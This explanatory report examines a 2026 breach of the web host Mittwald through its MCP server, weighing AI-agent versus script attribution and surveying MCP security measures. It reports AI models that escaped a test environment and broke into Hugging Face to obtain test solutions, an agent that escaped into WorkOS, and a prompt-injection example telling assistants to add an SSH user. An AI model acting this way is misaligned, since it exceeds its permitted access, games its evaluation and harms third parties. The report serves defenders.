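The argument for AI is stronger if the fast steps were also varied. An intruder in an unfamiliar hosting account has to look around and decide what to try next based on what they find. The bakery's shop may run on WordPress and the next client's site on TYPO3, with different files in different places. A script can handle only the situations its author foresaw, whereas an AI agent can read an unexpected result and choose a suitable next step within seconds. Meyer may have meant this when he wrote of steps that would take a person much longer, since thinking usually takes a person longer than typing. Mittwald has a good case if its logs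 record this kind of behaviour, but it has not publicly said that they do.

The general trend also makes it more likely that the attacker used AI. Johannes Kinder, a professor of software security in Munich, said in ZDFheute's *Gefahr von Cyberangriffen* that incidents in Germany were rising partly because of AI, and that this had changed dramatically within months. But he also said that German police received reports of about 1,000 cyber incidents a day in 2025. The well-documented AI attacks are a tiny selection from a total that size, and they don't show what share of all attacks involved AI.

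### The case for a script

Log entries only seconds apart don't show that an attacker used AI, because an ordinary script can work that fast. For example, an agency's nightly script might check the backups of 40 client projects in a minute or two, which would take an employee most of a morning. Attackers were also using scripts long before language models existed.

The attacker could have prepared a script in the six days between first testing the flaw and exploiting it, and tried it out on the test accounts. Mittwald publishes instructions for automating work through its programming interface, and projects on the same platform have much in common, so the attacker may have been familiar with the system by 27 October. The five minutes between registering the last account and exploiting the flaw look less remarkable if the attacker had everything ready.

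The attacker's caution is less typical of an off-the-shelf AI tool. Help Net Security describes the tools of autumn 2026 as fast rather than stealthy, and says they leave traces that help with detection. Mittwald says its attacker spent days imitating an ordinary customer. But a person could have done that part and left the rest to an AI agent. In a campaign by VAPOR PANDA, a hacking group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China, a human operator guided ARTEX agents at the important decisions.

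"Seconds" is too vague to separate the explanations, but exact times might help. An agent usually has to wait for its model to decide the next step, and the wait varies with the difficulty of the decision. A script has no such wait, so very short and regular gaps between requests would suggest a script. This test is still unreliable, because a single decision by an agent can start a tool that sends dozens of requests at once, and a careful programmer can add random pauses to a script.

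### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how often the evidence would turn up under each explanation. Evidence that would turn up equally often under two explanations doesn't change their relative chances.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose AI agents carried out 400 of 1,000 automated attacks on web hosts, and scripts carried out the other 600. Before anyone looks at the logs, the chance that a given attack used an agent is 40%. The table shows how each of four findings, taken alone, changes that chance.

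| Finding in the logs | Agent attacks with it (of 400) | Script attacks with it (of 600) | Chance of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only seconds apart | 360 | 540 | 40% |
| The same steps in the same order in every project | 80 | 420 | 16% |
| A quick and suitable response to an unexpected error | 200 | 30 | 87% |
| The name of an AI attack tool in the attacker's files | 120 | 1 | 99% |

Steps only seconds apart occur in 90% of attacks, whether or not an agent was used. Finding them leaves 900 possible attacks, of which 360 used an agent, so the probability is still 40%. An investigator who started at 70% would also have stayed at 70%. The errors, however, occur in 50% of agent attacks and only 5% of the others, so finding them leaves 230 possible attacks, 200 of them by agents.

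The speed in Mittwald's logs makes it unlikely that a person typed every command, so the example leaves out attacks by hand. Meyer compared the attacker with a human, and the logs support him on that. Martin, however, asked about the comparison with a script.

Fast steps could also be somewhat more typical of agents, particularly in a system the attacker doesn't know well. If only 270 of the 600 script attacks were that fast, the finding would raise the chance that the attacker used an agent from 40% to 57%. That would be reason to take Meyer's claim seriously, but not enough to state it as fact.

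Mittwald's logs may contain findings like those further down the table. The attacker reached 56 projects, and investigators could compare what happened in each. A script is more likely if the attacker did the same things in the same order everywhere, even where they made no sense, and an agent is more likely if the steps changed to suit each website. Leftover instructions in ordinary language would also suggest an agent, as would requests for plausible-sounding files that never existed, since language models sometimes make things up.

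Adaptation alone would not settle whether the attacker used AI, because programmers can write rules for expected problems. For example, NadMesh, a network of hijacked computers that searches the internet for vulnerable services, drops any target after ten attempts without a result. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) reports that researchers took this as an attempt to avoid decoys. Dropping these targets looks like judgement in a log, but a simple counter can produce the same behaviour.

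### How other victims recognised AI

Other companies that reported AI-aided attacks in 2026 relied on evidence that varied widely in quality. An attack's speed alone is the weakest evidence, traces of a particular tool are better, and records from the company that ran the AI model are the best.

About ten hours passed between the attacker's first probe and the release of a fake software update, according to Help Net Security. OPSShield, the security software maker, also attributed this speed to attackers' use of AI to read unfamiliar code and write custom tools in hours instead of weeks.

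This argument is somewhat better than Mittwald's. A script can run in seconds, but somebody must first understand the target and write the script, and AI shortens that work. Mittwald's attacker had six days for it. Still, a skilled team could perhaps do it in ten hours, or could have studied OPSShield's product earlier. OPSShield acknowledged that its logs did not record the exact request that let the attacker in, and it did not know how the attacker had obtained the key for uploading updates, so the ten hours are counted from the first probe it knows about.

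Chainstack, which provides infrastructure for blockchain companies, had more evidence. The Block reports that an attacker entered one of its test systems on 26 October and that the company detected the intrusion on 31 October. 24-ore's *Chainstack zbulon sulm kibernetik me agjentë të inteligjencës artificiale* reports that Chainstack named ARTEX as the tool with high confidence because it had found variants of the name "artex" in everything the attacker left behind. An attacker could plant a false name, but it is hard to see what they would gain by doing so everywhere. The intrusion lasted five days, and Chainstack identified an AI tool without relying on the attack's speed. On 10 November, Chainstack also published technical details that other companies could compare with their own logs.

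Traces are less informative when they show only that the attacker had an AI tool. The security firm Dream Research investigated attackers who had used the PHP2Shell flaws to break into 25 servers. It found Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi among their tools, but AI's exact role remained unclear, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*. Many programmers have Claude Code installed, and an attacker might use it to break in, to sort the results or for something unrelated.

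Researchers can say more about an attacker's use of AI when they recover the attacker's working material. In November the security company CloudSEK obtained a toolkit of more than 900,000 files and a log of stolen data with 1.9 million lines. TechRadar's *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* reports that CloudSEK concluded the attackers had used AI to find targets, check stolen login details and rank them by value. Amazon got more direct evidence from decoy systems that posed as services providing access to language models. ARTEX agents sent these decoys requests that contained the agents' working memory. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, Amazon could read how the campaigns were run, but it cautioned that the attackers had not necessarily breached every target in those records.

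The Hugging Face case is the best test of what a victim can work out from its own logs, because the answer later came out. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and separate the real damage from decoy activity. The attack appeared to use a framework for security research, but Hugging Face could not tell which model was behind it. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions.

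Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off, and they had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the solutions to the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face had been right about the agents, but it had not been able to tell from its logs that they came from a laboratory's experiment and that no criminal was behind the attack.

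OpenAI had much better evidence because it had run the models. Its security team noticed the activity, and outside advisers including CrowdStrike helped check what the models had done. The announcement also embarrassed OpenAI, which makes it more credible. The software company WorkOS similarly learned the source of a breach because the person responsible came forward. Help Net Security reported that a security researcher had been evaluating ARTEX when an agent escaped the test environment and got into a WorkOS sales application.

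The provider of a hosted AI model can sometimes identify its use in an attack even if the attacker doesn't disclose it. The provider may be able to see the instructions and replies, whereas a victim sees only the requests that reach its own systems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations. According to UNIAN's *Розробники чат-бота Claude заявили про першу у світі кібератаку за допомогою ШІ*, Claude did about 80 to 90% of the work, and Anthropic blocked the accounts and notified the targets.

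These records are not always available. If an attacker runs an open model on their own computers, no provider has records of it. The attackers in the CloudSEK case used stolen AI accounts, so a provider's records might lead to another victim. An investigator also has to know which provider to ask. In the VAPOR PANDA campaign, CrowdStrike identified DeepSeek as the main model but could not identify a second commercial model.

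No AI provider has publicly linked its models to the Mittwald attack, and Mittwald has not named a tool. On the published evidence, Mittwald's claim that the attacker used AI is no better supported than OPSShield's and much less well supported than Chainstack's.

### A target built for AI

Martin's headline accurately describes an "alleged AI-aided cyberattack" that "exploits assistant interface", but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that one AI attacked another. Whether AI helped the attacker is a separate question from whether the attacker got in through a service built for AI assistants. Mittwald has confirmed only the second, that the attacker got in through its MCP server.

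NadMesh looks for computers that run AI models and gives MCP servers top priority, but The Hacker News mentions no AI among its operator's tools. The operator wants the cloud login details that such computers often hold. An MCP server that stores many customers' tokens is attractive to attackers for the same reason, whether or not they use AI.

At Chainstack, by contrast, the attacker used AI agents but got in through a test system that still had its default administrator password, a mistake companies have made for decades.

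The normal traffic on Mittwald's server might also mislead investigators. It came from AI assistants, so requests that looked AI-written would not have been unusual there. Signs of AI would be stronger evidence in the projects the attacker entered afterwards, where most of the usual visitors are people and ordinary programs.

### What the answer would change for defenders

If Mittwald found that the attacker had used a known agent framework, other web hosts could search their own logs for the same traces. They would have good reason to do so quickly, because agents let one group attack many targets at once. CrowdStrike counted more than 200 targets in 11 days in the VAPOR PANDA campaign, though it confirmed further activity inside only nine of them. An AI provider could also look for the attacker's account and close it. Agents leave a lot of activity to search for. In one VAPOR PANDA intrusion,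 the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens (small units of text, unrelated to session tokens).

Whether the attacker used a script or an AI agent would also affect which defences are likely to keep working. A script may fail when a company changes the page or interface it was written for, while an agent may find a way around the change. Microsoft warns that attackers with ARTEX can vary their network addresses and other identifying details to get past simple blocks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. Decoys are more promising, and Microsoft says they reduced the attack traffic reaching real systems.

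It would also matter for estimates of future attacks. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. A web host that had counted on being too small or obscure to attract a skilled attacker would have to reassess its risk. But the FBI's warning applies whether or not Mittwald's attacker was one of these people, so a host doesn't need to wait for that answer before reassessing.

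Most of the immediate work would be the same whether or not the attacker used AI. Microsoft found that ARTEX uses only existing techniques. SANS Internet Storm Center's commentary on the Hugging Face breach, *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, likewise argues that AI "doesn't change the fix", and recommends narrow permissions, login details that expire quickly and monitoring of automated accounts. A stolen token gives a script and an agent the same access. Either can go through an agency's projects before anyone at the host reads the first alert, so the host needs automatic limits.

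Hosts should also prepare their own AI tools for investigating attacks. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company had to use an open model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen login details in the logs from leaving its systems. A host investigating a scripted attack could have the same problem, since a safeguard that reacts to attack commands would do so whoever wrote them.

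For the bakery and its agency, the answer changes almost nothing, because the clean-up and the duty to report are the same either way.

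## The second attack and its aftermath, 12 November to early December 2026

Overnight into Thursday, 12 November, attackers exploited a flaw in Mittwald's company website, mittwald.de. Mittwald took the site offline. As a precaution, it also closed all SSH access, the customer centre (a separate customer portal) and mStudio, which had reopened less than five days earlier.

This account of the second attack comes from Cornelißen, who drew on Mittwald's status page and on what the company told heise online.

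### The damage according to Mittwald

Mittwald told heise that nobody had taken over the website or replaced its pages with their own. The company also said it had found no sign that anyone had accessed its internal systems. Customers' websites and mailboxes kept running throughout, so the bakery's shop could keep taking orders while its agency could not log in to mStudio.

But the attackers did exploit a flaw, and an attacker can sometimes read a website's data without changing its pages. Company websites often collect contact-form enquiries or newsletter addresses. Cornelißen reports no statement on whether mittwald.de held such data or whether the attackers read any. Mittwald would be the controller of that data because the site is its own, so the bakery would not have to report a breach of it to a data protection authority.

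Cornelißen dates the heise article to 12 November, so Mittwald had probably investigated for less than a day when it said it had found no access to internal systems. In the first attack, it had taken eight days to notice the intruder. But by 12 November its staff and outside experts were already examining its systems closely, so they were less likely to have missed something obvious.

Cornelißen gives no reason beyond precaution for closing the whole customer platform because of a flaw in a company website. One good reason would be that customers often reach a login page through the company's site, so someone able to alter that site could send agency employees to a fake login page and collect their passwords.

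The closure interrupted agencies that were still checking their accounts after the first attack. An agency with 40 projects that was halfway through its search for unknown SSH users on Wednesday evening could not continue until Friday. But the closure also locked out any SSH users the first attacker had added.

### Whether the same attacker returned

The only published basis for thinking the same attacker was responsible is a phrase in Cornelißen's article. Citing Mittwald's status page, he writes that "the attackers" struck again, but his opening paragraph says only that a second attack followed.

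This is weak evidence, because the phrase may come from Mittwald, which could have compared the logs of both attacks, or may just be Cornelißen's summary of the status page. His article is also inexact in at least one place. It says Mittwald, when asked, could not clearly distinguish AI tools from ordinary scripts, whereas Martin reported only that the company did not immediately respond. A note under Cornelißen's article says that AI helped to edit or write it and that editors checked the result.

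The first attacker could plausibly have come back, since they had spent two weeks getting to know the company's systems before losing their access on 4 or 5 November. If so, the new way in would be mildly good news for Mittwald, because it would suggest that the stolen tokens no longer worked.

A different attacker is also plausible. The first breach was widely known by then, and a host known to be in trouble may attract other attackers. Attacks on public websites were also common that month. CERT.at's *End-of-Day report* (2026), a daily bulletin from Austria's computer emergency team, listed active attacks on several widely used website programs in late November alone.

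Mittwald could settle the question if it found the same tools in both attacks, or a link to one of the accounts registered in October. It has not published any such finding.

### What returned on 13 November

Mittwald reopened mStudio, SSH and the customer centre around midday on Friday, 13 November, and its own website that afternoon. The second closure therefore lasted a day and a half at most, compared with about two days for the first.

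The MCP server stayed offline "until further notice", and Mittwald referred customers instead to its command-line tool, a program that users install on their own computer and control by typing commands.

The agency employee who wanted a new subdomain for the bakery can no longer ask ChatGPT in a browser to set it up. But some AI assistants, particularly those made for programmers, can run commands on the user's computer, so an agency that uses one might still be able to hand much of the work to it.

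A command-line tool also normally keeps one user's login details on that user's computer, whereas the MCP server handled the tokens of many agencies in one place. An attacker would have to break into the agencies' computers one at a time to collect the same number of logins. But a small agency may protect its laptops less well than a web host protects its servers.

### The promised postmortem

The second attack came midway through the week for which Meyer had promised a detailed account of the first, and it forced Mittwald to close systems it had just reopened. This probably explains why the company missed its deadline for the account.

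By 13 November Mittwald had again announced a postmortem. Cornelißen mentions no new date for it and does not say whether it would cover both attacks or only the one on the website. Mittwald does not appear to have published a postmortem on either attack by early December.

CERT.at's bulletins from 23 November to 1 December weakly support this. They do not appear to include any news about Mittwald, although they cover German incidents as minor as a data leak at a company that handles product reviews for the drugstore chain dm. But the bulletins are selective, and their editors could easily have missed a quiet update on a status page.

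Three weeks is not unusually long for investigating an attacker who was active for two weeks and reached 56 projects, but some facts can come out sooner. On 23 November, for example, an attacker ran commands on six servers of Hex.pm, a service from which programmers download shared code. Within two days it was public that the flaw had been in Hex.pm's code since February 2016, and that the team had updated every server within about 15 minutes of the first malicious request. The team had also replaced the keys that sign sessions and access tokens, which logged out every user.

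Hex.pm had an easier task because the attack on it lasted minutes and left less to reconstruct. But Mittwald, too, could say whose code contained the flaw before finishing its work on all 56 projects, unless it is waiting for others to fix a shared library.

The postmortem would also be the natural place to revise the count of compromised projects, which was still 56 on 13 November, after the second attack.

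### Authorities and customers

Cornelißen's article does not mention a criminal complaint or any action by a data protection authority, and it does not describe how agencies reacted.

It would be early for an authority to have reached a decision, since such cases often take many months. This one would also be split among authorities in several states, each of which may see only a few projects rather than the whole breach. The reports are not normally public.

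Meyer had predicted on 7 November that AI attacks would become more frequent, and by the end of the month several governments were giving similar warnings. According to summaries in CERT.at's bulletins, the head of the BSI spoke of "cyberattacks at bargain prices", because AI tools were making attacks cheaper and faster. Swiss and Italian agencies warned of automated attacks by AI agents on critical infrastructure, and the American agency CISA issued advice on defending against ARTEX and similar tools. None of the summaries mentions Mittwald. The warnings support Meyer's prediction but are not evidence about who or what attacked his company.

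Another warning in the bulletins is more useful to a business like the bakery. Watchlist Internet, an Austrian service that tracks online fraud, reported in November that criminals were posing as real marketing agencies. They wrote to companies that had worked with those agencies and tried to get them to approve a 600-euro payment.

Nothing connects this fraud to the data from Mittwald. Agencies often list their clients on their own websites, so the criminals would not have needed stolen e-mails to identify them. But someone who had read an agency's e-mails could make the same trick more convincing by mentioning details such as the order form the bakery had asked for the week before. A client whose agency was affected should check unexpected invoices by calling the agency on a number it already has.

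### The attacks on Ionos and webgo

Two other German web hosts disclosed attacks within a month of the discovery at Mittwald. Ionos, the much larger of the two, is based in Montabaur. On 29 November it began investigating an outage of its VPN gateways, which provide encrypted connections between customers' own networks and their servers in its Public Cloud. A day later, readers wrote to heise suggesting that a cyberattack was the cause, according to HeadTopics' *Cyberattack disrupts Ionos cloud VPS and other services*, a summary of heise's reporting.

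Ionos confirmed the attack on 2 December after heise asked about it, saying, "Our security systems identified unauthorized access to our Public Cloud." The disruption affected sites in Germany, France, Britain, Spain and the United States. Heute's *Cyberangriff auf Ionos legt Cloud-Dienste lahm* reports that, besides the VPN connections, customers had trouble with cloud servers, the control panel and the load balancers that distribute traffic among servers.

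Ionos filed a criminal complaint against unknown persons and told customers to renew all their login details and certificates. It has not said whether the attackers took customer data. The German news article *Webgo und Ionos melden Cyberangriffe* reports that the VPN gateways were still down on the morning of Sunday, 6 December, a week after the outage began. Ionos hoped to restore them that night.

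Unlike at Mittwald, where most websites stayed online, some of the servers and connections that Ionos customers' own services depended on failed.

The other host, webgo in Hamburg, has just over 50 employees and serves private customers and small and medium-sized businesses. Attackers got into its customer and contract management system on 3 December. The company noticed the breach the next day and announced it that evening. According to HeadTopics' *Cyberangriff auf Hoster webgo*, a summary of an article by the technology site ComputerBase, webgo had closed the flaw and largely completed its own investigation, but it was still unclear how much data the attackers had copied.

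The data at risk includes names, addresses, bank details and invoices. webgo says that, as far as it knows, the attack did not affect its hosting systems or the content of customers' websites. It filed a criminal complaint and is working with the BSI.

The attackers may also have seen service PINs and some domain transfer codes. A transfer code authorises moving a domain to another provider. Someone who moved the bakery's domain could redirect its visitors and e-mail without touching the website. webgo reset the PINs and warned customers about fake payment demands.

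There were other victims in the same days. CERT.at's bulletin of 30 November lists the WEMAG group, which runs websites for small German municipalities and businesses. Its hosting provider, which the bulletin does not name, was offline after an attack. Like the bakery, those municipalities depended on a host they had probably never dealt with.

No published evidence links the attacks on Ionos or webgo to the one on Mittwald. *Webgo und Ionos melden Cyberangriffe* lists attacks within ten days on hosts, financial companies, a transport service provider and town halls. It calls the timing striking but says nothing so far points to a common culprit. The article does not mention Mittwald.

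The details the companies have confirmed do not suggest a link either. The attackers reached an AI assistant connection at Mittwald, a cloud platform at Ionos and a contract database at webgo. One group could have used three different ways in, but the attacks could also be the work of separate groups. Germany has so many cyber incidents that three attacks on web hosts within about five weeks could well be a coincidence.

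## Earlier failures of AI assistant connections and ways to limit the damage

Connections between AI assistants and outside services had failed in several ways before the attacker first tested Mittwald's server. Most of the known cases involved MCP servers, and one involved an AI tool with access to an employee's Google account.

### Cases before October 2026

In August 2025 the security company Trend Micro counted 492 MCP servers that anyone on the internet could use without logging in and that did not encrypt their traffic (*Über das Netzwerk exponierte MCP-Server sind Backdoors*). By May 2026 its count had risen to 1,467 (*Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit*). Both numbers come from the company's own scans, and it sells protection against such risks. MCP was spreading quickly, so the rise doesn't show that operators had become more careless.

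In September 2025 Koi Security, another security company, reported that an MCP server called postmark-mcp was copying its users' e-mails. The package let AI assistants send e-mail through the Postmark service. Its developer had taken the code from a legitimate project of the same name, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. Fifteen versions worked as promised, and the next one added a line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside server. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* gives Koi's rough estimate of 300 affected organisations, which assumes that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The developer deleted the package from the download site, but that did not remove it from users' computers, according to Koi in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals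 Emails*.

The MCP function of nginx-ui, a program for managing the widely used web server software Nginx, accepted requests without checking for a login, so an outsider could change the settings and take over the server. A fix came out in mid-March 2026, but attackers exploited the flaw on servers that still ran the old version. heise's *Patch now! Attackers take control of Nginx servers* cites researchers who found almost 2,700 vulnerable installations, 235 of them in Germany, through a search engine for internet-connected systems. It was unclear how many of these the attackers had entered.

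In April, the hosting platform Vercel (2026) disclosed a breach that began when an attacker compromised Context.ai, an AI tool used by one of its employees. Trend Micro traced the break-in to stolen access tokens for Google Workspace, Google's office software. The attacker took over the employee's Google account, then their Vercel account, and read some customers' environment variables, settings in which programmers often keep passwords and API keys. Techzine's *Vercel hit by attack via compromised AI tool* reports that Vercel had no evidence that the attacker had read any variables that customers had marked as sensitive. According to heise's *Attack on Next.js manufacturer Vercel* (2026), Vercel's chief executive suspected that the attackers had used AI and remarked on their "surprising speed". Meyer later made much the same argument.

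KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that the MCP project published five security notices, with fixes, for its official TypeScript library on 20 October 2026. No source connects the notices to Mittwald.

These cases went wrong at different points, so different measures would have helped.

| Case | What failed | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | A malicious server | Checking the source and every update before installing |
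| Servers in Trend Micro's counts | Missing login checks | A login, or no access from the internet |
| nginx-ui | A software flaw: the MCP function did not check for a login | Installing the fix or switching off the MCP function |
| Vercel | Excessive rights: a connected tool's tokens led to a whole account | Fewer rights for the tool, and marking stored keys as sensitive |

In the Mittwald breach, a software flaw exposed tokens that carried wide rights. Narrower rights would have done little to limit the damage from postmark-mcp, because it had to handle e-mail to work.

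### Login checks

The current MCP specification dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes login checks optional, but a server that uses them over the internet should follow the specification's rules.

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidates from two search engines and sent each one an MCP greeting. Of the 7,973 servers that answered correctly, 41% offered their tools without any login. This independently supports Trend Micro's warning, but the percentage overstates the danger, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

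A login system can also be faulty. The researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth, the login standard Mittwald recommends, and found at least one flaw in each. They had identified 2,428 such servers but could fully test only these 119, so the result may not hold for the rest. They also assumed that an attacker could not break into the MCP server itself, whereas Mittwald's attacker read tokens stored there.

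### Tokens with fewer rights

A service can limit a token to certain actions or projects. With a read-only token, the agency's assistant can look at the bakery's settings but not change them. A thief with that token can't delete the website or add an SSH user. But if the token lets them read the shop's database, they can still copy the customers' addresses. Over 90% of the tools in Trend Micro's first count gave direct read access to data.

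A token limited to one project keeps anyone who steals it out of the agency's other projects. The MCP specification has no predefined permission for this, so a web host has to define one and enforce it in its own systems.

The specification recommends that clients start with few permissions and ask for more when they need them. Suppose the assistant has a read-only token when the employee asks it to create the bakery's new subdomain. The server refuses the request and names the missing permission. The client opens a login page, the employee approves the extra permission, and the client repeats the request with a new token.

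The Model Context Protocol specification advises servers to request all the permissions an action needs at once, because requesting them one at a time interrupts the user with repeated trips to the login page. But the protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists drawbacks to requesting every possible permission at the start. Users decline dialogs with too many permissions, and if the service has to revoke a token that covers everything, all the work that depends on it stops.

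It can also be hard to say which permission is the smallest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permissions Google publishes for 517 APIs. Any of several permissions may be enough for the same action, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. If one permission lets a program read all of a user's documents and another lets it edit only the documents it created, neither is smaller.

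The same difficulty affects tests of AI agents. ToolPrivBench, for example, checks whether an agent uses a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do. According to its paper, the test excludes scenarios in which it was unclear which tool was more powerful, so it leaves out some of the hardest choices.

Permissions also tend to accumulate. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a server that starts with read access, gets write access for a new feature and keeps it after the feature is removed. Someone who then steals the server's login details can do more damage than if it had only the access its remaining features need. Somebody has to review old permissions regularly, and a small agency may never do this.

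### Short lifetimes and tokens for one service

The specification recommends short-lived access tokens but does not set a maximum lifetime. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires login servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for clients that can't store a secret securely, such as programs on a user's computer. If a thief and the rightful user both use the same refresh token, one of them will present an outdated copy, which the service can detect.

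Short token lifetimes work well against a single leak, such as a token someone finds in an old log file. They help less against an attacker who stays on the server and can read each new token as it arrives. They also make the service depend on frequent renewals. If a renewal fails during a long job, the job stops until the user logs in again.

A token can also be limited to one service. Under the specification, the client has to name the MCP server when it requests a token, and the server has to reject any token meant for another service. The server also may not pass the user's token on to the API behind it, and needs a separate token for that API. A thief who steals the user's token at one service then can't use it at another.

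A web host would then have to issue and manage two tokens instead of one. The second token may also be stored on the MCP server, where an attacker who has broken in might be able to read it too.

The July specification also removed sessions at the protocol level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation fund that now looks after MCP. Those sessions, which let a server connect one request with the next, were different from the session tokens stolen at Mittwald. Akamai, a network and security company, welcomed the end of attacks on protocol sessions but warned that developers now have to build important security boundaries themselves. Access tokens remain, and servers still have to protect them.

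### Confirmation and alerts

A confirmation prompt in ChatGPT can't stop a thief who uses a stolen token in another program. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* explains that the July specification also lets a server pause an action and ask a human for confirmation. But the server sends its question to the program that made the request, so a thief running that program can answer it.

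The host would therefore have to ask the customer some other way, for example through a passkey or a code from their phone. This would be tiresome for every small change, and people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading. When a script runs overnight, nobody is there to respond. It makes more sense to require the extra check only for actions that are hard to undo or that create lasting access, such as deleting a project, creating an API key or adding an SSH user.

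Logs and alerts can shorten a theft, though they can't prevent it. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the American intelligence agency, criticises many MCP systems for keeping no logs or only minimal ones. Without good logs, an attack is much harder to reconstruct, particularly on a server that many customers share. Trend Micro recommends recording the user, tool, details and result of every request. Such logs take up storage, and the host has to protect them because they can contain personal data or passwords.

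Useful alerts are harder to design. The weekly check described in Mittwald's documentation has an assistant go through all of an agency's projects, which may look much like a thief doing the same. If the host's staff get an alarm every time an agency runs this check, they will soon ignore the alarms. It would be better to trigger an alarm when new SSH users appear in ten projects within a minute.

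Customers can help limit the damage because they know what they asked their assistant to do. According to PCtipp, the Swiss host cyon says its customers can see everything the assistant does in their account and withdraw its rights with one click. This works only if customers check the activity, and an attacker who works at night may finish before they do.

### An agency with 40 projects

Suppose an agency looks after 40 projects, one for each client, and a thief steals the token its assistant uses. The token lasts an hour, about as long as Mittwald's access tokens. The thief's script copies a project's files, database and mailbox in one minute. Afterwards the agency needs two hours per project to look for unknown users and replace stored login details. All the numbers except the token's lifetime are invented.

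| | Token with full rights | Token for the bakery's project only |
|---|---|---|
| Projects the thief can open | 40 | 1 |
| Time needed to copy them | 40 minutes | 1 minute |
| Clean-up for the agency | 80 hours | 2 hours |
| Clients the agency has to inform | 40 | 1 |
| Assistant work that stops when the host revokes the token | All of it | Only the bakery's |

With full rights, the thief finishes copying all 40 projects 20 minutes before the token expires. A ten-minute token lifetime would protect 30 of them, provided the thief could not get a new token. But a thief who used the first minute to add an SSH user to every project could copy the rest later.

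The narrower token helps the other 39 clients but not the bakery, which loses its data either way. If the token is also read-only, the thief can't add an SSH user to the bakery's project but can still copy the orders if the token lets them read the database.

This is less convenient for the agency, which has to approve access for each client separately and can no longer run the weekly check across all projects with a single approval.

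The advantage also shrinks when the thief can watch the server for days. If the agency uses its assistant for five clients in that time, with a separate token for each, the thief can open five projects. If it runs the weekly check with 40 such tokens, the thief can collect all 40. The agency would do better to run the check with a token that covers every project but can read only the list of members and the results of scheduled jobs. A thief could use that token to learn the clients' names but not to read their mail.

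### What would have limited the harm at Mittwald

Narrower rights would very probably have limited the damage, because the harm from each stolen token grew with the number of projects its user could reach. The same would be true of almost any flaw that exposed the tokens, except one that also let the attacker widen a token's rights. Mittwald has not described such a flaw.

Requiring separate confirmation for new SSH users and API keys would have made it harder for the attacker to prepare a way back in. It would also have given agencies some reassurance while they searched their projects for ones they did not recognize. Mittwald has not said whether the attacker created any, so it is unclear how much difference this would have made.

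Better alerts might have shortened the eight days between the exploitation and its discovery. But Mittwald has not said which alerts it already had or what led it to discover the attacker. A login requirement alone would probably have achieved little, since the attacker could have registered an account.

The value of shorter token lifetimes depends on whether the attacker could read the server's tokens once or repeatedly. After a single read, most of the access tokens would have been useless within an hour or so, but an attacker who could keep reading them would have had a steady supply even with a ten-minute lifetime. It also depends on whether refresh tokens were stolen, which Mittwald has not said.

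It is just as hard to judge whether limiting each token to one service would have helped. If the stolen tokens had worked only at the MCP server, they would have become useless when Mittwald switched it off on 4 November. But the attacker may also have been able to read any separate tokens the server held for the API behind it. The specification requires servers to store tokens securely. Encryption protects tokens from someone who copies the storage, but not necessarily from someone who can read them while the server is using them.

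Outsiders also can't tell whether an update or a code review would have prevented the breach. An update would have helped only if the mistake was in a shared library and a fix already existed. A review before launch might have found a mistake in Mittwald's own code, but reviewers can miss mistakes.

### Ordinary security or a new problem

Writing after the Mittwald breach, David argues that MCP servers need the same protection as any other programming interface, and recommends limited tokens, logging and a review before launch. The flaws Akamai found in three popular MCP servers were all of familiar kinds, such as missing login checks and unchecked input in database queries, and so was the flaw in nginx-ui. Developers have known how to avoid these mistakes for many years, and the mistakes would be just as serious in a service unrelated to AI.

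The NSA agrees that the traditional measures remain necessary but considers them insufficient, because AI agents bring "novel and systemic risks". In April, it had already published guidance with Australian and other agencies on what it called the "unique risks" of such agents (NSA, 2026). An agent chooses its own steps, and text from a stranger can influence which ones it chooses.

Suppose someone uses the bakery's contact form to send a message instructing AI assistants to add a new SSH user. The agency's assistant reads the message while summarising the day's enquiries and follows the instruction. The server receives a request from the right customer with a valid token, so a login check can't catch it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* describes three flaws in Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a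 program that tracks changes to code. Attackers could have triggered them through prompt injection in a web page or project description that an assistant reads. Anthropic fixed the flaws in December 2025.

Techzine also advises companies to judge an agent's permissions as a whole, because a combination can be dangerous even if each permission seems harmless. The NSA gives an example from GitHub, where programmers store code. Users of GitHub's MCP server could give an assistant access to both their private and public projects, and a malicious tool could then copy private material into a public project.

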